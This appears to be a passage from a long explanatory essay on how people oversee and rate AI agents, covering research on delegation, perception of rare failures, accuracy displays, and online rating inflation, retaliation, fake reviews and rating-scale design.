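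Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, think that some apparent algorithm aversion is instead a preference for keeping decisions for oneself. They ran two laboratory experiments with financial incentives, one on hiring and the other on forecasting. Participants said separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when the researchers told them that both performed better than the participants themselves. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, which would be surprising if distrust of machines were the main problem.

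The comparison with a human can't by itself rule out overconfidence, because people who overrate their own forecasts would be reluctant to delegate to anyone. Showing people their own record next to the AI's could help separate overconfidence from a preference for deciding themselves. Overconfident people should then delegate more, while people who simply like to decide should still keep the task. Yin and colleagues showed people both scores on a feedback screen, and reliance rose afterwards, so overconfidence may be part of the explanation.

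Wanting to keep control of a decision isn't necessarily a mistake. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, asked people to choose between options that combined different levels of control and benefit, and found that the trade-off they made depended on the context. In the first invoice example, checking cost about $1.50 more per invoice than it saved. A manager who has to answer for every payment can use the agent's track record to work out that cost, and may still decide that staying in control is worth it.

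### Rare failures on paper and in practice

People also respond differently to a rare failure when they read about it than when they learn about it from experience. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others pressed buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before choosing which gamble to play for money. In one problem, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled it.

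Much of the gap arises because people stop sampling too early. The students typically tried each option about seven times, and there is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that a 10% event won't happen in seven tries. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices and found that small samples were the largest cause. But some of the gap remained even when people had seen outcomes at close to their true frequencies. When one option was risky and the other safe, people also seemed to weigh probabilities differently depending on how they had learned them. Users face this kind of choice when they decide whether to let an agent pay, which is the risky option, or check the payment first, which is the safe one.

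If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of payments, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that a manager will see no mistakes in the first 50. After those 50 payments, even a manager who catches every mistake would have observed a failure rate of either zero or at least 2%.

Managers who read the correct figure may give it too much weight. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, people act as if small stated probabilities were larger than they are. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for the weight people give to a probability *p* is

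*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With their estimate of γ = 0.69 for losses, a stated 1% chance counts about as much as 4% should.

If 1% of payments are wrong, a wrong payment costs $300 and a check costs $5, an unchecked payment has an expected loss of $3, so the check isn't worth it. A manager who gives that 1% chance a weight of 4% acts as if the expected loss were $12, and keeps checking. A manager who has never seen a mistake may act as if the expected loss were zero. Skipping the check is the right choice here, but the same manager might also skip it when a mistake would cost $10,000 and the expected loss is $100. These predictions come from experiments with gambles, so researchers still need to test them on people who oversee agents.

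Showing people the failure rate once may not be enough, because their own experience soon outweighs it. When people choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to take the certain loss at first but prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds of feedback. A manager might similarly be too cautious just after reading the record and too relaxed after a month without a mistake. Showing the failure rate next to every approval might help, but Yin and colleagues displayed the stated accuracy with every prediction and its influence still fell.

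### What a general warning does

Many AI products give users a general warning instead of performance figures. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better warnings help people who ask language models about their health. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read cards describing particular risks, with examples. Some cards were specifically about health risks, and some participants also read about how language models work and why the risks arise.

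The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered it more than general cards did. But people did not become more confident in deciding when to use a language model. Their average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. There was some evidence that people who knew more about AI became more confident after reading the cards.

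This doesn't show whether the cards improved anyone's decisions, because the researchers measured confidence, not how many good or bad choices people made. Confidence was already high, and may have been too high for some people. The cards did make people less inclined to prefer AI to a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with a condition, but not for companionship.

Still, an overseer can't learn the agent's failure rate from a warning. In the earlier example, the agent paid all 190 invoices from known suppliers correctly but only four of ten from new ones. Suppose the manager expects 97% accuracy on both kinds and a warning lowers this to 90%. Their estimate for known suppliers is now further from the agent's record, and their estimate for new suppliers is still 50 points too high. Separate figures for known and new suppliers would correct both estimates. But nobody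 in the health study saw performance figures, so the study can't show whether people would have used them well.

### Percentages, frequencies and figures by task

Researchers have tested several ways to present accuracy figures, with mixed results. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people had a machine's help in judging whether texts were deceptive. Telling them the machine's accuracy increased their trust in its predictions, even when the stated figure was 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Perhaps people took any precise figure as a sign that someone had tested the machine properly.

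Explaining the percentage as a number of correct predictions out of a given total removed nearly all of this effect. People who read "50%" with such an explanation trusted the machine about as much as those who saw no figure. An overseer may therefore find "six wrong payments in 200" easier to interpret than "97% accurate". But these explanations worked by reducing trust, which would be a disadvantage if the machine deserved that trust.

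Accuracy figures don't always increase trust. In the speed-dating experiment, people told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate relied on it about as much as people told nothing about its accuracy. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), a later study of deception detection, guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust. The studies used different tasks and materials, so it is hard to tell which differences in their results come from how the accuracy information was presented.

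Breaking performance down by type of case looks more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants read descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail. The descriptions made people working with the AI more accurate overall in two of the tasks, one involving reviews and the other birds. People relied more on the AI in all the other cases, where it was more accurate, and this effect was more consistent than any improvement in catching the errors they had read about. The researchers suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups.

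The invoice manager might respond in the same way. Someone who knows only that the agent makes mistakes in 3% of cases has reason to worry about every payment. If the record shows that all the mistakes involved new suppliers, the manager can check those payments and let the others through. Having fewer approvals to read might also help the manager stay attentive.

None of these studies tested a list of recent cases, which is probably the easiest kind of record to add to an agent's control screen. Such a list could mislead people. If the agent is wrong on 1% of payments, its last ten will include no mistakes about 90% of the time. The list could also strengthen people's tendency to give recent results too much weight. But it would let the manager open a payment and see what went wrong, so it could be useful alongside the full count.

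In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) argues that giving people more information doesn't automatically improve how they rely on AI. It helps when they can use it to tell reliable systems from unreliable ones, compare the AI's judgment with a human's, or see when to challenge a decision. By that standard, a record for the invoice agent should include the manager's own error rate on the same kinds of invoices. Without it, the manager can't tell whether taking the work back would reduce mistakes.

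### Does anyone open the log?

In these experiments, researchers gave people the figures or told them where to look. No published study seems to have measured how often overseers open an AI agent's log without being told to. Erlei and colleagues come closest, because their labels appeared only when participants moved the mouse over a system. Participants with labels chose better systems, so many of them must have looked. But a tutorial had explained the labels, looking took only a moment, and every correct answer earned money. Checking a log would take more effort for a manager with 300 invoices waiting, who would have to open a separate screen and might have to work out the error rate from a list of events.

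Some overseers may also prefer not to see an agent's performance record. Irlenbusch cites privacy research by Svirsky (2022), which found that people may avoid learning about the consequences of their choices when the information would be uncomfortable. A manager who has approved hundreds of payments without reading them might avoid learning the agent's error rate for the same reason.

Even people who look may find little information. Zhou, Tu and colleagues cite a count of model cards, which describe AI models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 17.4% had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

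Companies that sell agents could study this directly, since their software can record when a user opens the log and when that user changes the agent's permissions. Comparing the two would show how often people look at an agent's results before giving it more freedom.

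## Why do online ratings rise until they say little?

A firm that has never used an agent has no log of its own, but it may be able to read other customers' ratings. Online marketplaces have relied on ratings for more than two decades because buyers usually can't judge quality until they have paid. Someone hiring a programmer online, for example, can't tell from a profile whether the code will work. Previous clients know whether the programmer's code worked for them, and if they report it honestly, good programmers get more work and bad ones have a reason to improve or leave.

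Ratings are most useful when buyers want the same thing. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment in which ratings steered people to the better product when everyone agreed which one was better, but didn't help them find a suitable product when tastes differed. Customers of an invoice agent all want it to pay the right supplier the right amount, so their ratings could be useful for judging whether it does. But they may disagree about how long its notes should be, and a new customer would learn little from a single average about whether the notes would suit them.

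Even where buyers agree, ratings can be hard to use because nearly all of them are excellent. The median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and a seller with 98% is in the bottom tenth. In early 2017, nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago earned the driver five stars.

### Better work or lower standards?

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in all five online marketplaces they examined. According to the study's 2020 version, two were for freelance work, one was for home rentals, one was for short-term rentals of a durable asset, and one was for services in which the platform chooses the provider.

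On one of the freelance marketplaces, the employer rates the worker after each job, giving one to five stars on each of six qualities, such as skills and communication. The platform combines these into one score. The share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% at the start of the researchers' records to 85% at the end, in 2016. Scores of three stars or fewer, once common, almost disappeared.

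Some of this rise may have been deserved. Bad workers may have left, the platform may have become better at matching people with jobs, and prices may have fallen. Filippas and colleagues found a similar rise among first-time employers, new workers, cheap jobs, expensive jobs and the two most common types of task, so a change in who was using the site can't easily explain it. But they couldn't test every possible improvement separately, so they needed a second measure of employers' satisfaction, preferably one that employers had less reason to exaggerate.

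They used the written comments that employers leave alongside the stars. A lukewarm comment does a worker less damage than a lukewarm score, because comments are harder to compare across workers and the platform doesn't average them. The researchers trained a statistical model on 1,492 reviews from the earliest quarter of their data to predict the stars from the words. They then applied it to all the later comments to estimate how many stars those employers would have given under the early standards. The gap between the actual and predicted scores is their estimate of inflation.

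The actual average rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 at the start of 2016, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. Inflation therefore accounts for 0.61 of the 0.90-star rise, or about 68%. When the researchers trained the model on 10,555 reviews from a later period instead, the share was about 57%.

The 2019 version includes a simpler check that needs no model. The researchers compared the star ratings given with 7,300 pairs of identical sentences, one from 2008 and one from 2015. The same sentence came with 0.11 more stars in 2015, about half of the overall rise of 0.21 stars between those years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

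The exact share of the rise in ratings that comes from inflation is uncertain. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the published article, estimates it at 35% to 45% or more. The published article attributes "much of" the rise to inflation. The researchers consider their figures lower bounds because written praise can inflate too. For example, one employer described a piece of work as the most impressive coding "in the history of software development".

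But the method could also overstate inflation. Many comments are as short as "good job", which an employer might write after either decent or excellent work. If employers became happier but kept writing "good job", the extra stars would reflect their greater satisfaction, but the method would still count them as inflation. This explanation is less convincing for the extra star given to work described as "terrible".

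### Candid in private

The platform also ran an experiment that gives better evidence about employers' motives. From April 2013, in addition to the public rating, it asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. It told them that neither the worker nor other employers would see the answer.

About 15% of employers said privately that they would "probably not" or "definitely not" hire the worker again, but fewer than 4% of public ratings in the same period were three stars or lower. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave four stars or more. Almost none praised a worker in private but gave a bad public rating.

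In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell, while the average public score that the same employers gave for the same jobs rose slightly. These employers seem to have become less satisfied, but the public scores they gave didn't reflect it. This comparison doesn't depend on interpreting comments, although it covers only a short period.

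In March 2015, the platform began to show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores had come in, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. This suggests that fear of retaliation wasn't the only reason employers had been generous in public, since they could still have scored workers candidly without being identified.

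The effect was small at first. After the change, the formerly private scores averaged about 0.13 points higher than the scores predicted from the comments. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which compares each employer's scores before and after the change, the gap started at about 0.07 points and then grew by about 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average score would have risen from 9.1 to the maximum of 10 in about seven years, though Filippas and colleagues expected the rise to slow near the top.

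Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers feel guilty about harming a worker's prospects, and that this guilt is enough to inflate ratings even when nobody can trace them. This is probably right, but the platform made the change for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group of employers whose scores stayed private. The researchers also mention that workers may have started telling employers how much the private score now mattered, in which case some of the rise would come from social pressure instead of guilt.

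### How rounding up feeds on itself

Guilt can explain why ratings are too high, but not why they keep rising. If employers had always rounded up by half a star, the average would have been half a star too high from the start and stayed there. For ratings to keep rising, employers must find it increasingly hard to rate honestly.

Filippas and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. A bad rating harms the worker, and some employers dislike causing that harm, so they round up. This raises the average, so a rating that used to be ordinary now looks poor. An employer who honestly gives that rating now harms the worker more than before, so more employers round up.

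Suppose employers rate 100 jobs. The work is excellent in 20 cases, good in 60 and disappointing in 20, and honest ratings for these would be five, four and three stars. The quality of the work never changes, but more and more employers round up:

| What employers do | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average | Share of 4-star ratings given for disappointing work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 20 | 60 | 20 | 4.0 | 0% |
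| Half of those with good work give it 5 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 4.3 | 0% |
| Those with disappointing work give it 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4.5 | 40% |
| The rest of those with good work give it 5 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 4.8 | 100% |

Four stars was at first an average rating that meant good work, but as ratings rose, it came to mean disappointing work and put a worker in the bottom fifth. If an employer still gives four stars for good work, which is honest by the old standard, future employers will read the rating as a complaint.

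Uber passengers face the same problem. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* quotes one man as saying that four stars means "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". Uber also announced that riders who gave fewer than five stars would have to explain why. That may produce useful detail about bad trips, but it makes an honest four-star rating more trouble to give.

In the researchers' formal model, an employer who has received bad work rounds up if

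*b* ≤ *c* × Δ*w*,

where *b* is the value the employer places on telling the truth, Δ*w* is what the worker loses in future pay from a bad rating, and *c* is the share of that loss the employer feels as a cost of their own. Suppose honesty is worth $15 to an employer who feels 5% of the worker's loss. If a bad rating costs the worker $200, the employer feels $10 of it and tells the truth. If the loss grows to $400, the employer feels $20 and rounds up.

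However, the loss doesn't grow in the basic version of this model, which has only two ratings, good and bad. Only bad work earns a bad rating, so a bad rating always means the same thing. As more employers lie, a good rating becomes weaker evidence of ability, and the gap between the two narrows. Suppose half of workers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%. If every employer is honest, they expect a worker with a good rating to succeed 68% of the time and one with a bad rating 32%, a gap of 36 points. If every employer who receives bad work lies, the 68% falls to 50% and the gap narrows to 18 points.

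The basic model explains why employers start to round up and why the rise in ratings slows. This fits the data, in which ratings rose by more than half a star in 2007 alone and much more slowly later. But the model doesn't capture the growing harm from bad ratings that drives the loop. For that, it needs either a scale with more than two steps, as in the table, or some employers who report terrible work however much that harms the worker. A bad rating then becomes more damning as the milder complaints disappear. Filippas and colleagues explore a version of the model that includes such employers.

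### What a crowded scale can still show

Ratings can be useful even when the average is high. In the last row of the table, nearly everyone has five stars, but buyers can still identify all the disappointing work from the 20 four-star ratings. They can no longer recognise excellent work, though, because it received only a quarter of the five-star ratings.

The freelance marketplace showed a similar pattern while the platform was asking its private question. The published figures imply that about 5% of employers who gave a public score above 4.75 privately said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, compared with about 57% of those who gave a lower score. A lower score was therefore a strong warning, even though about four in five scores were above 4.75. But about a quarter of the dissatisfied employers had also given a score above 4.75, and readers could not have identified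 them.

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, are more optimistic about ratings. In their model of eBay, each seller is either high or low quality, and buyers update their opinion of a seller using Bayes' rule. After 25 sales and about 17 ratings, the model classifies 95% of sellers correctly. Assuming that every new seller is high quality would be right 69% of the time.

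Buyers in this model can learn quickly because the two kinds of seller are very different. Hui and colleagues asked 1,000 American online shoppers how often each kind provides a good experience, and the average answers were 88% for high-quality sellers and 49% for low-quality ones. The researchers then chose the model's remaining numbers to match eBay's records. Buyers in the model rate at least 74% of good experiences, but can rate as few as 7% of bad ones.

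This makes both kinds of seller look excellent. Based only on those minimum rates, about 99% of a high-quality seller's ratings would be positive, compared with about 91% of a low-quality seller's. The gap widens with more ratings: after 17, about 80% of high-quality sellers would have no negative ratings, compared with fewer than 20% of low-quality sellers. Buyers in the model also see which sales went unrated and treat missing ratings as a bad sign.

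Hui and colleagues tested part of the model on real sales, using sellers who had received a negative rating by mistake, which the buyer later withdrew. While the mistaken rating was visible, other buyers were about four percentage points more likely to rate the seller. This fits the model's assumption that people rate more often when their experience adds new information about the seller. It doesn't confirm the 95% figure, which comes from simulated sellers, because nobody knows real sellers' true quality.

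The figure also depends on generous assumptions. Buyers in the model know the seller's whole history and exactly how biased the ratings are, whereas a real buyer may glance at "98% positive" and take it as high praise. The model also has only two kinds of seller, while many buyers face a finer choice, such as between a seller who satisfies 99% of customers and one who satisfies 97%. Even if every customer rated honestly, the first would have a 78% chance of a spotless record after 25 sales and the second a 47% chance, so a spotless record would hardly distinguish them.

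These results are compatible with reputation inflation. Hui and colleagues assume that each kind of experience keeps the same meaning and that buyers' willingness to report it follows fixed rules. Under those assumptions, readers can learn to correct for the bias, as a teacher can subtract a few points from the marks of a colleague known to be generous. Filippas and colleagues describe standards that change over time, which makes the correction much harder. In the table, a worker who always did good work at the start and one who always did disappointing work at the end would both average exactly 4.0.

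The freelance marketplace reduces this problem by most prominently showing a worker's score from the last six months. But recent scores can't show differences that raters no longer express. If the last 20 employers in the table also gave five stars, all 100 ratings would be the same, and no calculation could identify the disappointing work. In their 2017 version, Filippas and colleagues report that as scores in the freelance marketplace rose, they became less informative about workers' quality.

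When ratings are bunched together, differences in raters' standards can also put sellers or products in the wrong order. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* (2025) studied film ratings on two platforms and found that experienced users tended to rate higher-quality films than novices did, but gave lower ratings than novices for more than 98% of films. Good films therefore got harsher judges, which pushed the averages closer together. Correcting for this reversed the order in more than 8% of comparisons between films. Something similar could happen with AI agents if the most demanding firms choose the best ones.

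Ratings can mislead even when raters honestly report their satisfaction, because satisfaction depends partly on price. *Harvesting Ratings* shows that in a market where customers rate value for money, a low-quality newcomer may charge little at first to collect good ratings for later. This would not show up as inflation in the written comments, because the customers really were pleased. A count of wrong payments is not affected by price or inflation, as long as the firm keeps the same definition of a wrong payment.

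### Would people inflate the ratings of software?

Filippas and colleagues expect little inflation when people rate products instead of other people, because few reviewers feel bad about harming a product. They note that product ratings tend to be lower and more spread out, and cite a study in which Amazon reviews became more negative over time. Because an AI agent is a product, its users might rate it honestly too. But neither they nor Hui and colleagues studied AI agents, so applying their findings to agents requires inference.

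Few people are likely to feel sorry for the agent itself, though more might if it behaved like a human. Filippas and colleagues describe research which found that hotels received fewer bad reviews on a travel website after they began replying to reviews, although the hotels had not improved. They suggest that guests found the replies embarrassing, or realised that a bad review harms a real person. An agent that answered a low rating with a polite apology might have the same effect on its users.

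The rater's own stake in the agent probably matters more. Suppose the invoice manager persuaded the finance director to buy the agent. If the manager gives it three stars a month later, the director may wonder why the manager recommended it. Or suppose a colleague spent half a year building the agent, and a poor score could end the project. The manager then has much the same reason to round up as an employer rating a freelancer, because a person's prospects depend on the score.

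Keeping ratings private might let a manager who is protecting a colleague be candid, as the employers were. But it might not change the generous score given by a manager who needs to believe that they chose well.

The rest of the loop should work the same way for software as for people. If most agents on a marketplace average 4.8 stars, buyers will see 4.0 as poor, whatever it meant when the marketplace opened. The harm from an honest rating also depends on what people do with it. If a firm switches off every agent that falls below 4.5, one frank four-star rating could end a colleague's project. If nobody acts on the scores, users have little reason to exaggerate them or even to collect them.

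A firm could test this by asking two groups of employees to rate the same agent, once under their names and once in private. The first group would have chosen or built the agent, and the second would only have used it. If both groups gave higher scores under their names, that would suggest concern for colleagues or pressure from them. If the first group gave higher scores than the second even in private, they would probably be defending their own decisions. The firm would need verified outcomes from each group's tasks to check that the agent had not worked better for one group than for the other.

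## What else distorts reputation systems, and which repairs have worked?

Many buyers leave no rating, which adds to the distortion from inflation when those buyers are less satisfied than the rest, as they were on eBay. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that buyers complained to eBay about far more of their purchases than they rated negatively.

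An ordinary eBay score ignores buyers who leave no rating, because it divides a seller's positive ratings by the number of ratings. Nosko and Tadelis divided by the number of sales instead. Two sellers who each have 95 positive ratings and five negative ones both have an ordinary score of 95%. But if one made 200 sales and the other made 110, their scores on the new measure are 47.5% and 86%, respectively.

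The 47.5% doesn't mean that fewer than half the buyers were happy, since many of the silent ones probably were. The figure is for comparing one seller with another. Suppose satisfied buyers leave a positive rating 70% of the time, while dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one 10% of the time and otherwise stay silent. After 200 sales each, two sellers would look like this:

| | Seller who satisfies 90% of buyers | Seller who satisfies 70% of buyers |
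|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 126 | 98 |
| Negative ratings | 2 | 6 |
| Positive share of ratings | 98% | 94% |
| Positive share of sales | 63% | 49% |

The ordinary score shrinks a 20-point difference in quality to about four points, which a buyer could easily overlook. Counting all sales leaves a 14-point gap and preserves the ratio between the sellers, since 63/49 equals 90/70.

The measure works only if satisfied customers are about equally willing to rate every seller. Sellers who knew about it could also raise their score by nagging happy customers for ratings. Nosko and Tadelis avoided that problem by keeping the measure hidden. In an experiment, they ranked sellers who did well on it higher in eBay's search results for a random group of buyers, and those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. That matters to the platform because a buyer disappointed by one seller may blame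 the whole site and leave without rating anyone.

Platforms can also try to get more buyers to rate. In Hui and colleagues' model of eBay, buyers learn a seller's quality faster if everyone has to leave a rating. They learn almost as fast if the platform persuades only dissatisfied buyers to leave one.

*Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses an experiment in which Airbnb tried paying guests to write reviews. The experiment ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings that had received a booking but no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who hadn't written a review after eight or nine days. For a randomly chosen half of the listings, the reminder offered a $25 coupon for a review.

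The coupon raised the share of these guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon didn't change what guests who would have written a review anyway said, the extra reviews must have averaged about 4.3 stars. So it brought in reviews from some of the less satisfied guests.

But the extra reviews didn't help the market. Listings in the coupon group got more bookings but for shorter stays, so they sold no more nights, and any effect on revenue was too small to detect. Complaints didn't fall. Guests who stayed at these listings after the review went on to use Airbnb less, which suggests that some of them had booked places that didn't suit them.

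Fradkin and Holtz give several reasons. Most listings would soon have received other reviews anyway. Airbnb showed an average only after three ratings and rounded it to the nearest half star, so averages of 4.41 and 4.48 would both have appeared as 4.5. The paid reviews were also less accurate, since guests who wrote one for a coupon had worse experiences than other guests who gave the same number of stars.

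### Fear of retaliation

Some buyers don't complain because the seller could retaliate. Until 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, and a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and give a bad one in return for a bad one. eBay announced in January 2008 that sellers were leaving retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers. That May, it stopped letting sellers rate buyers negatively.

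In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) tested whether the rule change improved the service by using satisfaction ratings that buyers had no reason to fear retaliation for, before or after the change. These ratings, added in May 2007, let buyers give one to five stars for the accuracy of the description, communication, shipping speed and shipping charges. eBay published only averages over the past 12 months, and only once a seller had at least ten ratings, so sellers couldn't tell who had given which.

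Among 5,224 sellers, the average rating rose by 0.058 stars from 4.71. That closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score and equals about 0.3 standard deviations of ratings across sellers. Sellers below the median before the change improved by 0.09 stars and the rest by 0.03. Some of that difference may be luck, since sellers who happened to get harsh ratings before the change would tend to score better afterwards anyway.

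Sellers did not leave eBay at a higher rate after the change. Klein and colleagues conclude that careless sellers found it easier to improve than to quit. The new rule made complaints more likely, so sellers had a reason to describe goods accurately and ship them on time.

The timing suggests that reputation inflation didn't cause the rise in star ratings. Before the change, the average was rising by less than 0.001 stars a month. When the researchers allowed for trends before and after the change, they still found a rise of 0.059 stars from October 2008. eBay also displayed a meaning beside each star rating (four stars for shipping speed meant that the seller had shipped "quickly"), which should have made standards less likely to drift. The main weakness of this evidence is that eBay changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group.

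Airbnb wanted hosts and guests to keep rating each other, because hosts need to know who they are letting in. It therefore tested simultaneous reveal, in which neither side can read the other's review until both have written one or the deadline has passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) uses stays that ended in May and June 2014 to compare this system with the old one, which published each review immediately.

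Guests became slightly more critical. Five-star ratings fell from 74% of their reviews to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that the average rating guests gave fell by 0.25%, or about a hundredth of a star. One-star ratings by guests fell by 31%, probably because guests could no longer retaliate against hosts who had criticised them. The new system therefore removed some undeserved blame as well as some undeserved praise.

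The new system also led hosts to write about 10% more reviews and guests about 2% more. Many seem to have been curious about what the other side had written. Once the other side had submitted a review, hosts were 74% more likely than under the old system to write theirs within a day, and guests were 39% more likely.

However, Fradkin and colleagues found no sign that the new system steered guests away from poor listings. A change of a hundredth of a star would usually disappear when Airbnb rounded the averages. Even without the threat of retaliation, reviewers have other reasons to be generous, such as the guilt that Filippas and colleagues describe. Airbnb adopted simultaneous reveal across the site anyway, in July 2014.

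### Forged reviews

A seller who can't earn good ratings may buy them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) examines large private groups on Facebook and other sites where Amazon sellers buy reviews. The researchers recorded by hand which products sellers were seeking reviews for, then tracked those products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon.

Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and a high average rating. After they did, a product's average rating and number of reviews clearly rose, but the rise didn't last. Once sellers stopped buying, one-star reviews became more common, especially for newer products. This suggests that the fake reviews had mostly helped poor products.

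The effect of forged reviews on sales is hard to measure because sellers who buy reviews may also advertise more or cut prices. A sharp but temporary shift in Amazon's policy helped researchers separate these effects, and they found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to buy reviews again when enforcement eases. Because the shift was temporary, it can't show whether permanent enforcement would drive these sellers out.

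It takes fewer forged ratings to raise a product's average when the product has few honest ones. If a product has 20 ratings that average 3.5 stars, another 20 ratings of five stars raise its average to 4.25. A product with 2,000 honest ratings and the same average would need 2,000 forged ones for the same gain.

Accepting ratings only from people who have bought the product makes forgery more expensive. eBay does this, according to Hui and colleagues, and Fradkin and Holtz think it makes fake reviews less of a problem on Airbnb. But a seller can recruit reviewers to buy the product and then secretly refund them. Suppose an item sells for $20, costs $6 to make and ship, and carries a $3 platform fee. If the seller refunds the full price and pays the reviewer $5, each forged review costs $14, so 20 of them cost $280. The seller makes $11 on each genuine sale, so the higher rating must bring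 in 26 more sales to cover that cost. Requiring a purchase therefore works best for expensive goods, or where the platform takes a large fee.

### New names and new sellers

Punishing a cheat may have little effect if the cheat can open another account for free. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that buyers can't treat a cheat much worse than a newcomer, because the cheat would return as a newcomer. The worst punishment available is therefore having to start again, which deters cheating only if starting again is unpleasant.

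In a simple version of the argument, a seller stays honest if

*g* ≤ *d* + *f*,

where *g* is the gain from cheating once, *d* is the income a seller loses by being a newcomer again, and *f* is the price of a new name. If names are free, *d* has to be at least as large as *g*. Suppose an established seller makes $100 a week and could make $600 by taking payment and not sending the goods. If buyers trusted newcomers as much as anyone else, the seller could cheat, change names and lose nothing. If newcomers make only $50 a week for their first 12 weeks, a new start costs $600, which is just enough to remove the temptation.

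Honest newcomers lose the same $600, which Friedman and Resnick call paying their dues. They proved that no other arrangement, including one that spares newcomers, can sustain much more cooperation. Their proof covers a large population whose members meet at random, can change their names, don't stay forever and occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because without them a community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheated, and never have to carry out the threat.

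A platform could charge for names instead. With a $600 entry fee, buyers could trust newcomers from the first day, but honest sellers who couldn't afford the fee would stay out. Friedman and Resnick also discuss giving each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced, so people could stay anonymous but couldn't escape their record.

Newcomers would have trouble getting started even if nobody cheated. The first employer to hire a beginner takes a risk, and their rating of the work then informs every later employer. The beginner and the later employers get most of the benefit, so each employer would prefer someone else to go first.

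*Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested whether breaking this deadlock would help. Amanda Pallais invited data-entry workers on oDesk, a freelance marketplace, to apply for ten-hour jobs. From the 3,767 applicants who had asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random, paying each at most $30, and gave them public evaluations, some detailed and some brief.

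Hiring workers substantially improved their later employment, and so did giving them a more detailed evaluation. Workers with more and less detailed evaluations had all done a job, so the difference between them must have come from what later employers learned from the evaluation. Under assumptions Pallais considers plausible, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost of the experiment.

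Beginners could in theory get started by accepting low wages at first, but few do. According to *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025), beginners think employers will take a low wage as a sign of poor work, and they are also unsure of their own ability. A first evaluation could help with both problems.

A first review helped workers on oDesk but not listings on Airbnb, probably because the Airbnb sellers would have got started anyway. Every listing in the coupon experiment already had a booking, and more reviews usually followed soon, whereas Pallais created jobs for people who might not otherwise have been hired. But if a platform gives every new account a paid job and a public evaluation, cheats who have lost their old accounts can claim them too, so the platform also needs some way to check that a new account belongs to a new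 person.

### Better questions

The answers people can choose from can also make ratings uninformative. When four in five ratings are above 4.75 stars, as on the freelance marketplace where ratings inflated, two randomly chosen ratings both fall in that range 64% of the time (0.8²). If ratings were spread evenly over five answers, two would match only 20% of the time.

Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari, in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2021), tested whether different wording would spread ratings out. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, they added a question to the form employers fill in after a job, and varied the question and its possible answers. Ratings were much less inflated than on the usual scale when employers saw versions that used specific descriptions and offered several favourable answers.

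A satisfied employer may feel that giving fewer than five stars is an insult. If the form replaces stars with specific answers, including "did everything I asked" and "among the best people I have hired", the employer can choose the first and still be polite. Readers also don't have to guess what an employer meant by four stars.

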